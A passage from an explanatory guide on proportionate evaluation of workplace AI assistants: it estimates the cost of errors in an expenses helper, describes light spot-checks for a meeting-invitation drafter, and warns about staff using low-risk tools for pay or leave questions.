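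A full evaluation is harder to justify for an assistant that tells office staff how to book rooms and claim expenses. If it gives 5,000 answers a year, 10% are wrong, and each mistake wastes five minutes, its errors waste about 42 hours a year. Even if the evaluation led to a perfect system, it would probably take more time than it saved over the life of the tool. Delay would also leave staff without something useful. The European and American rules reserve their strictest duties for high-risk or high-impact systems, and ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to the risk.

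For a tool that drafts meeting invitations, one person could read 50 to 100 random drafts, note the kinds of mistakes and make it easy for staff to report others. Users see most mistakes in these drafts immediately. Some measures may not apply. For example, the tool has no citations to check.

People may call a tool low-risk because of its intended use and then use it for something else. Staff who trust the expenses assistant may start asking it about sick pay or parental leave, where a wrong answer can cost a colleague a month's income. The organisation should therefore write down which uses the short evaluation covers and sample staff questions every few months. If more than a few concern pay or legal rights, it should block those topics or evaluate them properly.
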